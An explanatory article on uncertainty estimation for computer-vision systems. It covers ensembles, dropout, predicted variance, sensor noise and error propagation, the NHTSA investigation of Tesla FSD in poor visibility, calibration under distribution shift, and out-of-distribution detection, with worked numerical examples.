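Dropout produces varied predictions from a single network. It randomly switches off some of the network's internal signals at each training step, and engineers normally disable it when the network goes into use. If they leave it on, each pass over the same image gives a slightly different answer, and they can apply the entropy formula to the passes as if they were members of an ensemble. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, used 50 passes. One pass over a 640 × 480 image took 150 milliseconds on their hardware, so 50 passes one after another would take 7.5 seconds. Networks with dropout only in the last few layers avoid most of this extra time, because the earlier layers need to run only once per image.

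For a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian, a network can predict its own error variance. It has two outputs, the estimate *ŷ* and a variance *σ*², and trains on the Gaussian loss

loss = (*y* − *ŷ*)² / (2*σ*²) + ½ ln *σ*²,

where *y* is the true value. Suppose the estimate is 2 metres off. With *σ* = 1 the loss is 2.00, with *σ* = 2 it is 1.19, and with *σ* = 4 it is 1.51. The loss is lowest when *σ* equals the actual error. A small *σ* makes a large miss expensive, and the logarithm stops the network from giving a huge *σ* everywhere. The training data needs only true distances and no labels for uncertainty, because the network learns which kinds of picture go with large errors. Kendall and Gal found high predicted variance for distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another.

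The extra output adds almost no computation, but it covers only data uncertainty. To add model uncertainty, Kendall and Gal combined it with dropout:

total variance = variance of the estimates across passes + average predicted variance.

If three passes give distances of 10, 12 and 14 metres with predicted variances of 1, 1 and 4, the model uncertainty is 2.67, the data uncertainty is 2, and the total is 4.67 square metres.

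Evidential networks output a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. The network gives one positive number per class, and a class's expected probability is its number divided by the total. Outputs of (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give each class an expected probability of 50%. With (50, 50), nearly all the weight lies close to 50/50, and the entropy formula gives 0.99 bit of data uncertainty and 0.01 bit of model uncertainty. With (1, 1), every split from 0/100 to 100/0 is equally plausible, and the formula gives 0.72 bit of data uncertainty and 0.28 bit of model uncertainty.

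Evidential networks need only one pass, but the training labels include no target for how spread out the distribution should be. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) cites analyses showing that the spread depends heavily on a regularisation setting chosen by the engineer. The resulting figures can be used to rank images, but their absolute values mean little.

| Method | Networks to train | Passes per image | What it estimates |
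|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | Both kinds |
| Dropout with 50 samples | 1 | Up to 50 | Both kinds |
| Predicted variance | 1 | 1 | Data uncertainty |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | Both kinds |

### What more training data changes

If the definitions hold, more training data should reduce uncertainty in the model but not uncertainty in the data. Kendall and Gal tested this on Make3D, a collection of photographs with distances measured by laser. They trained networks on a quarter, half and all of its 400 training images, and also tested them on indoor scenes from another collection.

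| Training images | Test images | Data variance | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| 200 | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| 400 | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| 100 | Indoor scenes | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| 400 | Indoor scenes | 0.461 | 4.87 |

Model uncertainty fell with more training data and rose on unfamiliar scenes, while data uncertainty hardly changed. But model uncertainty has no fixed scale. The network trained on 400 images had lower model uncertainty on unfamiliar rooms than the network trained on 100 images had on familiar scenes, so an alarm threshold set for one network would not suit the other.

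Kendall and Gal concluded that data uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar images, but their second experiment fits that claim less well. They trained a network to label every pixel in street scenes and then showed it indoor scenes. Model uncertainty rose almost ninefold, but data uncertainty also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Training on four times as many street scenes did not lower model uncertainty on the indoor scenes, which went from 0.0109 to 0.0118. More training data reduces model uncertainty only if it resembles the images the model is uncertain about.

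### Checking each part against an outside signal

Researchers can't directly measure the true data or model uncertainty for a photograph, so they compare their estimates with something that should vary in the same way. Inoshita and Ueno used pictures of faces that ten people had each labeled with one of eight emotions. If the labels disagree, the expression is ambiguous, and data uncertainty should be high. To test the estimates of model uncertainty, they degraded the pictures with noise, blur and similar effects that the networks had not been trained on.

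On 3,563 undamaged test pictures, the data part of the uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with disagreement among the voters, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The model part, which should have had little to do with the votes, reached 0.59. The researchers also measured how often a damaged picture got a higher uncertainty score than an undamaged one, with 0.5 as chance. The model part averaged 0.599 and the data part 0.587. Each part did only slightly better than the other on its own task, and both rose when the pictures got worse.

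Even this small difference had some practical use. Inoshita and Ueno set a threshold on the model part that rejected 70% of the damaged pictures and kept 18% of the ambiguous but undamaged faces. A threshold on a single network's top score, set to reject as many damaged pictures, kept 10%. Both thresholds still discarded more than four in five of these ambiguous faces. On a different collection of faces, accuracy dropped from 86% to about 71%, while the model part barely separated the new pictures from the old, with a score of 0.538. Inoshita and Ueno call this a desirable lack of overreaction to a harmless change, but the error rate roughly doubled, which is harmful for anyone relying on the labels.

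Uncertainty estimates match human disagreement less closely on photographs of everyday objects. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet pictures that several people had labelled. For almost all the methods, the rank correlation between the estimated uncertainty and the disagreement among labellers was between 0.37 and 0.46.

### Do the two parts measure different things?

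Mucsányi and colleagues also applied the entropy split to the twelve methods that allow it. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99, so images that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. Some correlation is unavoidable because neither part can exceed the total, so both are close to zero on easy images. Ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so the models have learned less about them. But Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that these effects account for a correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the formula used for the split.

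The researchers separated the estimates of data and model uncertainty much more cleanly by taking them from different sources. One came from an ordinary network's scores, and the other from how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The correlation between the two estimates was only 0.15. The distance measure was the best of all the methods at detecting damaged images, but the researchers had tuned it on damage of the same severity, and it was no longer ahead when the damage was one level more severe.

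Mutual information has properties that some researchers consider faults. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) raised the objection, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) lists the properties. One is that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. The evidential output (1, 1), which treats every probability as equally plausible, gets 0.28 bit of model uncertainty, while the ensemble divided between 99/1 and 1/99 gets 0.92. Another is that the same gap between two members' probabilities gives different values depending on where it lies. Members at 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.03 bit, and members at 0.05 and 0.25 give 0.06.

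Grünefeld and colleagues prefer to split the variance for each class:

variance = average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the members + variance of *p* across the members.

This gives a model part of 0.01 for both pairs. It still gives the divided ensemble more model uncertainty (0.24) than the evidential output (0.08). That ranking is defensible because learning which half of the divided ensemble is right would almost determine the label, whereas learning the right probability behind (1, 1) might only show that it is 50/50.

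### Errors that all the members share

For anyone who relies on a low uncertainty figure, shared errors are a more serious problem than the choice of formula. Suppose five networks have never seen a cargo tricycle, and when shown one, each assigns "van" a probability of 0.97. The formula then gives 0.19 bit of data uncertainty and no model uncertainty, although the error comes entirely from what the networks have not learned.

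Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data where they knew the truth. They drew points from a curve that swings up and down quickly with almost no noise on the left, and runs smoothly with a lot of noise on the right. An ensemble should show high model uncertainty on the left and high data uncertainty on the right. Instead, its members all flattened the swings in the same way. Because they agreed, the estimated model uncertainty stayed low. The estimated data uncertainty rose because the Gaussian loss is lowest when the predicted variance matches the actual error, whatever caused it.

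Even without a shared error, an ensemble leaves out part of the uncertainty. Its members have different random starts but train on the same images, and other images might have led to different answers. Jiménez and colleagues measured the full variation by drawing 20 separate training sets and training ten networks on each. The results varied more than an ordinary ensemble of ten indicated. An ensemble whose members each trained on a different resample of one set still understated the variation. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating any estimate of model uncertainty as a lower bound and looking for shared errors separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

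The figure also depends on choices unrelated to the image. Heiss and colleagues point out that resampling the training data for each member increases disagreement, and settings such as the learning rate also change it. Engineers usually choose these settings for accuracy, so there is no reason to expect them to produce the right amount of disagreement. A single temperature cannot correct this, because it raises or lowers data and model uncertainty together. Heiss and colleagues therefore fit two constants on held-out data, a temperature shared by all members and a factor that widens or narrows the gaps between their logits. On text classification tasks, this lowered the log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing methods.

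### Whether the distinction is worth keeping

Whether uncertainty belongs to the data or the model depends on the information the model receives. A coin toss is the standard example of pure chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. Similarly, a model that sees one frame of the blurred plate cannot reduce its uncertainty about the digit, but a model that combines 25 frames might read it. Adding an input can also raise model uncertainty while lowering data uncertainty. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) shows two classes that overlap when plotted on one measurement and separate when plotted on two, but the second measurement also spreads the same examples over a larger space with more empty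 regions.

Some critics would drop the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR blog post, argues that popular definitions of the two kinds contradict each other. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) find that researchers use "aleatoric" for the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data and the average entropy of the members, three quantities that can differ. They would start with the decision to be made and its possible losses, and measure how much a given batch of new data would reduce the expected loss.

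Defenders reply that the distinction is sound and the mathematics is at fault. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) attributes this position to a 2026 paper by Sale and colleagues, and removes part of the dispute by showing that the competing formulas follow from different choices of loss. Log loss leads to the entropy split and squared error to the variance split, so two formulas can disagree about an image without either being wrong. The same derivation produces a third term, the gap between the average prediction and the truth. This term covers the errors that all members share, and nobody can calculate it without knowing the truth.

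The strongest practical evidence for the split comes from choosing which new examples to label. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information was often a poor estimate of how far uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, even in simple simulations. Yet models trained on examples chosen for high mutual information did better than models trained on examples chosen for high total entropy. They attribute this to mutual information tracking how much the model would learn from the next few labels, which is what matters when labelling in small batches. In the car park, the model part of the uncertainty can therefore help to pick which of 10,000 unlabelled vehicles to label first, even if the operator cannot use it to predict how good the system will eventually become.

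Data uncertainty may be easier to learn directly from people. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) added an output to a text classifier and trained that output to predict how much annotators disagree, so the ensemble had to estimate only model uncertainty. On restaurant reviews, the output had a correlation of 0.74 with how often annotators answered "unknown", compared with 0.35 for a standard ensemble. The comparison favours the new output because it was trained on annotators' disagreement and the ensemble was not. The method also requires several people to label each training example, and most image collections have only one label per object.

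## Uncertainty that comes from the sensor

Blur had removed detail from the image of the number plate in the car park before any model processed it. Every camera image is a measurement with errors, but a network normally treats the pixel values as exact.

### From light to pixel

A pixel counts photons, the particles that make up light. They arrive at random, so two pictures of the same wall give slightly different counts. Better electronics cannot remove this variation, called photon noise. The variance of the count equals its mean, so a pixel that collects 100 photons on average has a standard deviation of 10, or 10% of the mean, while one that collects 10,000 has a standard deviation of 100, or 1%.

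The electronics add read noise, which is the same size in dark and bright pixels. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (Feng and Zhou, 2026) simulates a camera with a read noise of 5 electrons, where each detected photon frees one electron. The variances of the shot noise and read noise add, so the total noise for *N* photons is √(*N* + 25). Read noise makes almost no difference at 10,000 photons, but at 10 photons it raises the error from 32% to 59%. Turning up the camera's gain brightens the picture but multiplies this noise as much as the signal.

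A longer exposure collects more light but adds motion blur. Suppose the image of a passing car moves at 500 pixels a second. Increasing the exposure from 1/200 to 1/50 of a second collects four times the light, which halves the relative photon noise, but lengthens the smear from 2.5 pixels to 10. Many cameras also have a rolling shutter, which records the rows of the picture one after another. If that takes 20 milliseconds from top to bottom, the car moves 10 pixels, so a vertical edge as tall as the picture leans by that amount.

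Resolution on the target is the number of pixels an object covers. With a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60° view, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 280 pixels high at 10 metres and 28 at 100 metres. Compression then discards fine detail, and at a fixed data rate it discards more when much of the picture is moving. Dirt on the lens hides the same patch in every frame, so averaging frames does not recover what is hidden. An error in the camera's assumed position puts everything in the picture at the wrong place on the map, even though the picture itself is unaffected.

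### What engineers can measure in advance

Metrology, the science of measurement, deals with such errors by listing each source and its size. For a camera, engineers can do only part of this before installation:

| Source | Measurable in advance | Varies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Photon noise | How noise depends on brightness | Amount of light |
| Read noise | Its size, from pictures with the lens covered | Little, apart from temperature |
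| Blur | Sharpness of the lens | Motion, focus, exposure time |
| Rolling shutter | Time to read all the rows | Speed of objects |
| Resolution on target | Angle that each pixel covers | Distance to the object |
| Compression | Encoder settings | Detail and motion in the scene |
| Lens dirt | Almost nothing | Where it lies and how thick it is |
| Camera position | Height and angle, from a survey | Wind, knocks, sagging mounts |

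Whether an error is random or systematic matters as much as its size, because random errors partly cancel out in a large count and systematic ones do not. Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman (2015), in *Multifactorial Uncertainty Assessment for Monitoring Population Abundance using Computer Vision*, studied a system that counted fish on a Taiwanese coral reef with nine fixed cameras over three years. Suppose the software finds 80% of the fish in clear water and 50% in murky water. If 1,000 fish pass in each of two months, one clear and one murky, the count drops from 800 to 500 although the population has not changed. Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman recommend sorting videos by image quality and measuring the error rates separately for each class. Their method assumes that the sorting makes no mistakes.

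When sensor errors vary during use, a system can try to estimate from each picture how much they affect its output. In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty for Mobile Robot Object Detection*, Ronan, Wang and Wang (2025) drove a small robot car along a two-metre track towards a stop sign while changing the lighting, the background and the speed. They used the picture's brightness, contrast and amount of edges, together with the car's speed, to predict how far the detector's confidence would fall below its level in the best conditions. Their predictions were typically off by 0.045, compared with 0.054 for always guessing the average fall, a modest gain for one sign on one track. They also removed the data from a few distances with unusual results, probably caused by glare, although a system meant to warn of unreliable detections would need to handle glare.

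### Carrying the error through to the output

Once the input errors have a size, there are two common ways to work out what they do to the output. The first is a linear approximation, which multiplies each input error by the slope of the output with respect to that input:

output variance = J Σ Jᵀ

Σ is the covariance of the inputs, J (the Jacobian) is the list of slopes, and Jᵀ is J turned from a row into a column.

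Suppose a camera 5 metres above a flat street locates people from the angle at which it looks down at their feet. The distance is the height divided by the tangent of that angle, which is about 9.5° for someone 30 metres away. The installer's figures have standard deviations of 0.05 metres for the height and 0.5° for the tilt. At that distance, each metre of height changes the answer by 6 metres, and each degree of tilt changes it by 3.23 metres. If the two errors are independent,

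variance = (6 × 0.05)² + (3.23 × 0.5)² = 0.09 + 2.61 = 2.70 square metres,

so the standard deviation is 1.6 metres. Almost all of it comes from the tilt. For someone 10 metres away, the same tilt error contributes only 0.2 metres.

The formula also works for a network, with pixel values as the inputs and a score as the output. Training software already computes slopes, so engineers can get J with little extra computation. The covariance matrix of six million pixel values has 36 trillion entries, but photon noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so only the six million variances are nonzero. Compression breaks this independence because it alters neighbouring pixels together.

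The second method is to run the model many times on perturbed copies of the input and measure how much the outputs vary. It doesn't need slopes and works for any model, including one that returns only a label. However, 100 runs of 20 milliseconds each take two seconds, which is too slow for a moving car unless the runs happen in parallel. The perturbations must also resemble the sensor's real errors. A real picture already contains noise, so adding the same amount again tests the model on pictures with twice the noise variance.

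The linear method fails near a decision boundary, where a small change in the input can change the answer. Suppose a detector's logit for "person" is 0.2, pixel noise gives it a standard deviation of 1, and the system reports a person whenever the logit is above 0. The noise would change the label in 42% of repeated runs. But the linear formula gives the label a variance of zero, because a tiny enough change to the pixels leaves it unchanged, making every slope zero. Applying the formula to the score instead of the label helps only while the noise is small. If the logit's standard deviation were 3, the formula would give the score a standard deviation of 0.74, which is impossible because the score lies between 0 and 1 and its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. Detectors contain many such boundaries, including the confidence cut-off and the step that deletes duplicate boxes.

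### Darkness, motion and distance

Feng and Zhou measured the effect of darkness with recordings from a car that carried two cameras. One was an ordinary colour camera. The other was an event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness, within microseconds. Both received the same view through a beam splitter, a half-silvered piece of glass. The test had 11,659 frames with 53,091 labelled vehicles and people. Frames counted as low light if at least 95% of their pixels were darker than 30 on a scale of 0 to 255. These are the average precision (AP) figures:

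| Frames | Colour camera, standard detector | Colour camera, detector trained on these roads | Event camera, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well lit (2,817) | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.420 |
| Low light (8,161) | 0.090 | 0.213 | 0.272 |
| Overexposed (681) | 0.378 | 0.238 | 0.235 |

Training on these roads more than doubled the colour detector's AP in low light, so model uncertainty caused much of the original loss. Even after training, its AP in low light was only about half its AP in good light. The low-light frames received about a hundredth as much light as the well-lit ones (6.7 stops less), which is enough to raise a pixel's error from 1% to about 11%.

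The dark and bright frames show different scenes, which could explain part of the gap. Feng and Zhou therefore artificially darkened six brighter recordings, adding photon and read noise for the colour camera. The colour detector's performance collapsed once the darkening exceeded a factor of 16 (four stops), the most the camera's gain could offset, while the event detector's performance declined gradually.

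Two features of the recordings favour the event camera. The beam splitter sent half the light to each camera, so the colour camera received one stop less light than it would have alone. In poor light, the annotators drew the boxes on pictures reconstructed from the event camera's data, so the labels may omit objects that only the colour camera recorded.

Fast motion also had a large effect. Among medium-sized objects that moved more than 20 pixels between frames, the colour detector found 11–19%, depending on the speed, and the best event detector found 39–60%. Most of the frames were dark, and cameras use longer exposures in the dark, so the colour detector's figures reflect both blur and darkness.

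A walking robot's camera shakes, which blurs the image and makes detection less reliable. *LOVON* (2025), which describes a navigation system for legged robots, reports that the detector missed its target in many frames while the robot ran, even though the target stayed in view. The system scores each frame for sharpness, replaces blurred frames with the last sharp one, and averages the detector's confidence over time. This raised the share of usable frames by about 25%, but during a long blur the robot acts on an old frame while its confidence score stays steady.

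*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) measured the effect of resolution on ship detection, using 47 satellite scenes with more than 24,000 labelled ships. The researchers degraded the scenes and retrained three small detectors for each combination of resolution, blur and noise. Halving the resolution from one metre per pixel to two shrinks a 20-metre boat from 20 pixels to 10. In the tests, it lowered average precision (AP) by a mean of 3.9 to 7.8 percentage points, counting a box as correct at an overlap of 0.5.

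Blur and noise mattered less until they were severe. At one metre per pixel, the score of one detector, YOLOv5s, fell from 0.412 with the sharpest optics tested to 0.327 with the most blurred. Moderate noise made little difference, and the worst results came from severe blur and noise together. Each figure comes from a single training run, and slightly worse settings sometimes scored higher than better ones, so differences of one or two points mean little. The researchers retrained the detectors on degraded pictures, so a detector that had not been trained on such pictures would probably show larger losses.

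A closer view does not always make a detector more confident. *PaniCar* (2025) tested detectors on a car with flashing emergency lights at distances from 3 to 30 metres, and average confidence was highest at 10 metres. The lights saturated much of the picture at shorter distances, and their glare hid the car at longer ones.

### Combining sensors that share an error

A second sensor can reduce uncertainty if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose two cameras estimate how far along a platform a person is standing, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.0 metres. The best weighted average gives each camera a weight proportional to one over its variance. The variances are 0.25 and 1, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the errors are independent,

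fused variance = 1 / (1/0.25 + 1/1) = 0.20 square metres,

and the standard deviation is 0.45 metres, a little better than the first camera alone.

Now suppose both cameras hang from one beam, and the beam's surveyed position has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. This error shifts both estimates by the same amount in the same direction, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Its variance of 0.09 has to be added once, after the fusion, which brings the total variance to 0.29 and raises the standard deviation to 0.54 metres. The formula J Σ Jᵀ gives the same answer if J contains the two weights and Σ includes the 0.09 both in each camera's variance and in the covariance between their errors.

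Leaving out those last entries treats the shared error as independent. With two cameras the result is 0.51 metres instead of 0.54, which hardly matters, but the gap grows with the number of measurements. Suppose a system averages 100 readings, each with an independent error of 0.5 metres and the same shared error of 0.3. Treating all the error as independent gives a standard deviation of √(0.34/100), or 0.06 metres. The correct value is √(0.25/100 + 0.09), or 0.30 metres. If the average puts the person half a metre behind the platform edge, the chance that they are over it is about 5%, but the calculation that assumes independence puts it at practically zero.

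Detecting the shared error requires an independent reference, such as a surveyed mark on the platform, because more readings from the same cameras would all contain it. Fusion also requires an error figure for each sensor. *Data-driven uncertainty quantification for multisensor analytics*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that automated analyses rarely include a measure of how much their output varies.

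Detectors can be combined without such figures, though with less control over the result. Feng and Zhou pooled the boxes from their colour and event detectors and kept the one with the higher confidence when two boxes of the same class overlapped heavily. This gave an AP of 0.333 over all frames, against 0.322 for the event detector and 0.271 for the colour detector. The method recovers objects that one camera missed, but it keeps the false detections of both. Both cameras looked through the same windscreen, so dirt on the glass could have obscured both views at once.

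### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's cars detect when their camera view has become too poor. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone and requires driver supervision. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced a system to detect a degraded camera view and alert the driver.

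NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises a preliminary evaluation that the agency opened in October 2024 and closed in March 2026 after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

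A detector gives no score to a vehicle it misses, so the warning has to come from a separate judgement about the image, which has its own threshold and errors. In its letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla for the confidence threshold behind each alert, the time from the first sign of an obstruction to the alert, and the system's counts of right and wrong detections. A car at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres a second, so it travels about 60 metres if the alert is two seconds late.

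NHTSA also asked what Tesla had changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. It asked why a 2024 update had turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The evidence so far does not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many miles FSD drives in glare or fog, and NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

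In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to Chakraborty's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026). In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the letter's 24 questions, including those about the crashes and the alert thresholds. By early December, the agency had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation. Tesla changed the software again in November, when it began releasing version 15 to early-access users, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Findings about the nine crashes may therefore not describe the version now reaching drivers.

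## Changing environments, new objects and hostile inputs

Glare and airborne dust changed how the road looked to Tesla's cameras, but the cars on it stayed the same. This is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it processes in use. Other kinds affect confidence scores differently, and one of them is not visible in the images.

### Four kinds of change

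| What changes | Camera example | Effect on the confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Look of the images | Fog settles in front of a street camera | Often falls, but by less than accuracy |
| Mix of classes | A fall alarm moves from a street to a hospital ward | Too low for classes that have become common, too high for those that have become rare |
| Meaning of a label | A building site stops accepting light bump caps as helmets | Stays the same, although some answers are now wrong |
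| Set of classes | A cargo tricycle enters a car park | Known classes still share a total of 1, so the top score can be high or low |

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added artificial clouds to satellite and aerial pictures to measure the effect of a change in appearance. Across 16 pretrained networks, mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clear pictures to 0.34 at the third of five severity levels and 0.15 at the fifth. Nearly all the networks became overconfident, and their expected calibration errors (ECE) ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 at the fifth level. Cloud covers the whole picture at that level, so no model could have stayed accurate, but a calibrated one would have lowered its confidence scores to match. The underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues found in some newer networks only delays this overconfidence.

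When only the mix of classes changes, a score can be corrected by converting it to odds and multiplying by the ratio of the class's new overall odds to its old ones. Suppose a fall alarm is calibrated on a street where 20 in 10,000 clips contain a fall, and a hospital installs it on a ward where 200 in 10,000 do. The overall odds of a fall rise from 1 in 499 to 1 in 49, a factor of 10.2. A clip with a score of 0.15 has odds of 0.176, which become 1.80, so the corrected score is 0.64.

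This correction requires the new mix, which *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) estimates from unlabelled data. If falls look the same everywhere, the alarm's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. With a recall of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 1% and alerts on 2.78% of the ward's clips, the share of falls *p* must satisfy 0.0278 = 0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.02. The method fails if the classifier can't tell the classes apart, or if the ward's clips also look different from the street's.

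A change in the meaning of a label cannot be detected from the images alone. On the building site, the model gives a worker in a bump cap the same "helmet" score of 0.95 before and after the rule changes. Detecting the error requires new labels made under the new rule.

### Calibration under real shifts

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues showed that temperature scaling works on familiar data but often fails under even a moderate shift, as Lehmann and colleagues recount. Much of the later research relied on artificial damage such as added noise. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, instead used changes that occur in practice. They trained 420 models on eight tasks:

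| Task | What differed in the shifted images |
|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, 17 classes | Subtypes within each class |
| Everyday photographs, 30 classes | Subtypes within each class |
| Wild animals, 182 classes | Location and mix of species |
| Photographs of objects, 345 classes | Sketches, paintings and clip art instead of photographs |
| Breast density in mammograms | Scanner |
| Disease in chest X-rays | Scanner, patients and share with disease |
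| Diabetic eye disease | Equipment, patients and share with disease |
| Tissue slides | Staining |

The researchers trained some models from random weights and made others by fine-tuning foundation models (large networks pretrained on huge and varied image collections) for each task. They compared five ways of training and ten ways of correcting the scores afterwards, and measured both ECE and the Brier score.

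Fine-tuned models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied. After a further test, the researchers attributed the gain to pretraining rather than to the models' larger size. Ensembling three models also helped in every setting, and ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results overall.

For ensembles, temperature scaling each member before averaging gave lower error on shifted images, while scaling the average often gave lower error on familiar ones. Averaging usually lowers the top score because some members disagree. A temperature fitted after averaging can undo this reduction on familiar images, where it is unnecessary, but this also removes it on shifted images, where it is needed.

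Methods designed for distribution shift often did no better than simple ones. Energy-based calibration, for example, sets a separate temperature for each image and also uses pictures unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues gave the same unrelated pictures, photographs of textures, to ordinary temperature scaling. They added about one texture for every ten calibration images, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target. Temperature scaling then did at least as well as the specialised method, even on medical scans that look nothing like textures. The benefit came from the extra pictures, and the choice of method made no significant difference.

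The textures probably raise the temperature, which lowers every confidence score. This improves a single model's calibration when its accuracy drops, but worsens it when accuracy holds. On five of the eight tasks, calibration error fell under shift but rose on familiar images. For ensembles, which are already less confident, adding textures often worsened calibration on both shifted and familiar images.

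When the scores were not corrected after training, the best training method combined targets slightly below 1 with a penalty on very confident outputs. It halved the ECE of standard training on shifted images for both sets of everyday photographs. After correction, no special training method consistently beat the standard one.

Lehmann and colleagues had worse results with ensembles, which did not stop calibration from collapsing under cloud. The five members of each ensemble differed only in their last layer and shared one frozen network, so they also shared that network's errors. A probabilistic last layer roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures, the same trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues found. The 16 networks' ECE rankings on clear pictures and under moderate cloud were also almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07). A buyer therefore learns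 little from calibration on clean test images about which model will be best calibrated in bad weather.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system could instead flag images that differ from its training data. Such a monitor reduces each image to one number and compares it with a threshold, often set so that 95% of familiar images pass. Three common choices of number are:

- **Top softmax score.** A low value counts as unfamiliar.
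- **Energy.** This is −ln(exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)), computed from the logits, and a high value counts as unfamiliar. Energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards: it is −3.4 for logits of 3, 2 and 1, and 5.6 for −6, −7 and −8.
- **Distance in feature space.** Before its last layer, a network turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Engineers record the mean *μ* of these features for each class and their covariance Σ. The distance of a new image with features *f* from a class is (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*), and a large distance to even the nearest class counts as unfamiliar. The covariance matters because a deviation of 4 counts as 16 along a feature whose standard deviation is 1, but only as 0.64 along one whose standard deviation is 5.

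Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment can make these numbers reliable. Training a network to separate cats from trucks and aeroplanes does not require it to learn what separates cats from dogs. When the researchers showed dogs to such a network, the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely. The distance ranked a dog as less familiar than a known object only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. The softmax score and the energy both measure doubt about which known label fits, so they flag familiar photographs that contain two objects and accept new objects that resemble a known class. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

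The usual remedies have limits too. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as "anything else" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on a wide range of pictures from outside its known classes improved detection on most tests, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. Model uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either, because it shrinks with more training data on familiar objects, while the number of possible new objects stays the same. Larger networks detected more new objects, but even the largest one tested had an error of over 5% that no distance measure could remove.

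Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the more practical objection that detecting unfamiliar images is not the same as detecting wrong answers. When they doubled the brightness of test photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened pictures would discard four right answers for every wrong one. They then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. In most tests it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, even when every unfamiliar image showed a new class, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or altered by an adversary.

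The proposed solution is to keep the existing monitors and judge them by how many wrong answers they catch. Doubt about the label is then useful, whatever its cause. One simple feature-based monitor caught 75% of errors on average, and 68% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Leaving the network's own training mistakes out of the monitor's reference data raised the share of errors caught to 77%. Monitors also ranked differently on catching errors than on detecting unfamiliar inputs, so a test of unfamiliarity can lead an engineer to pick the wrong one.

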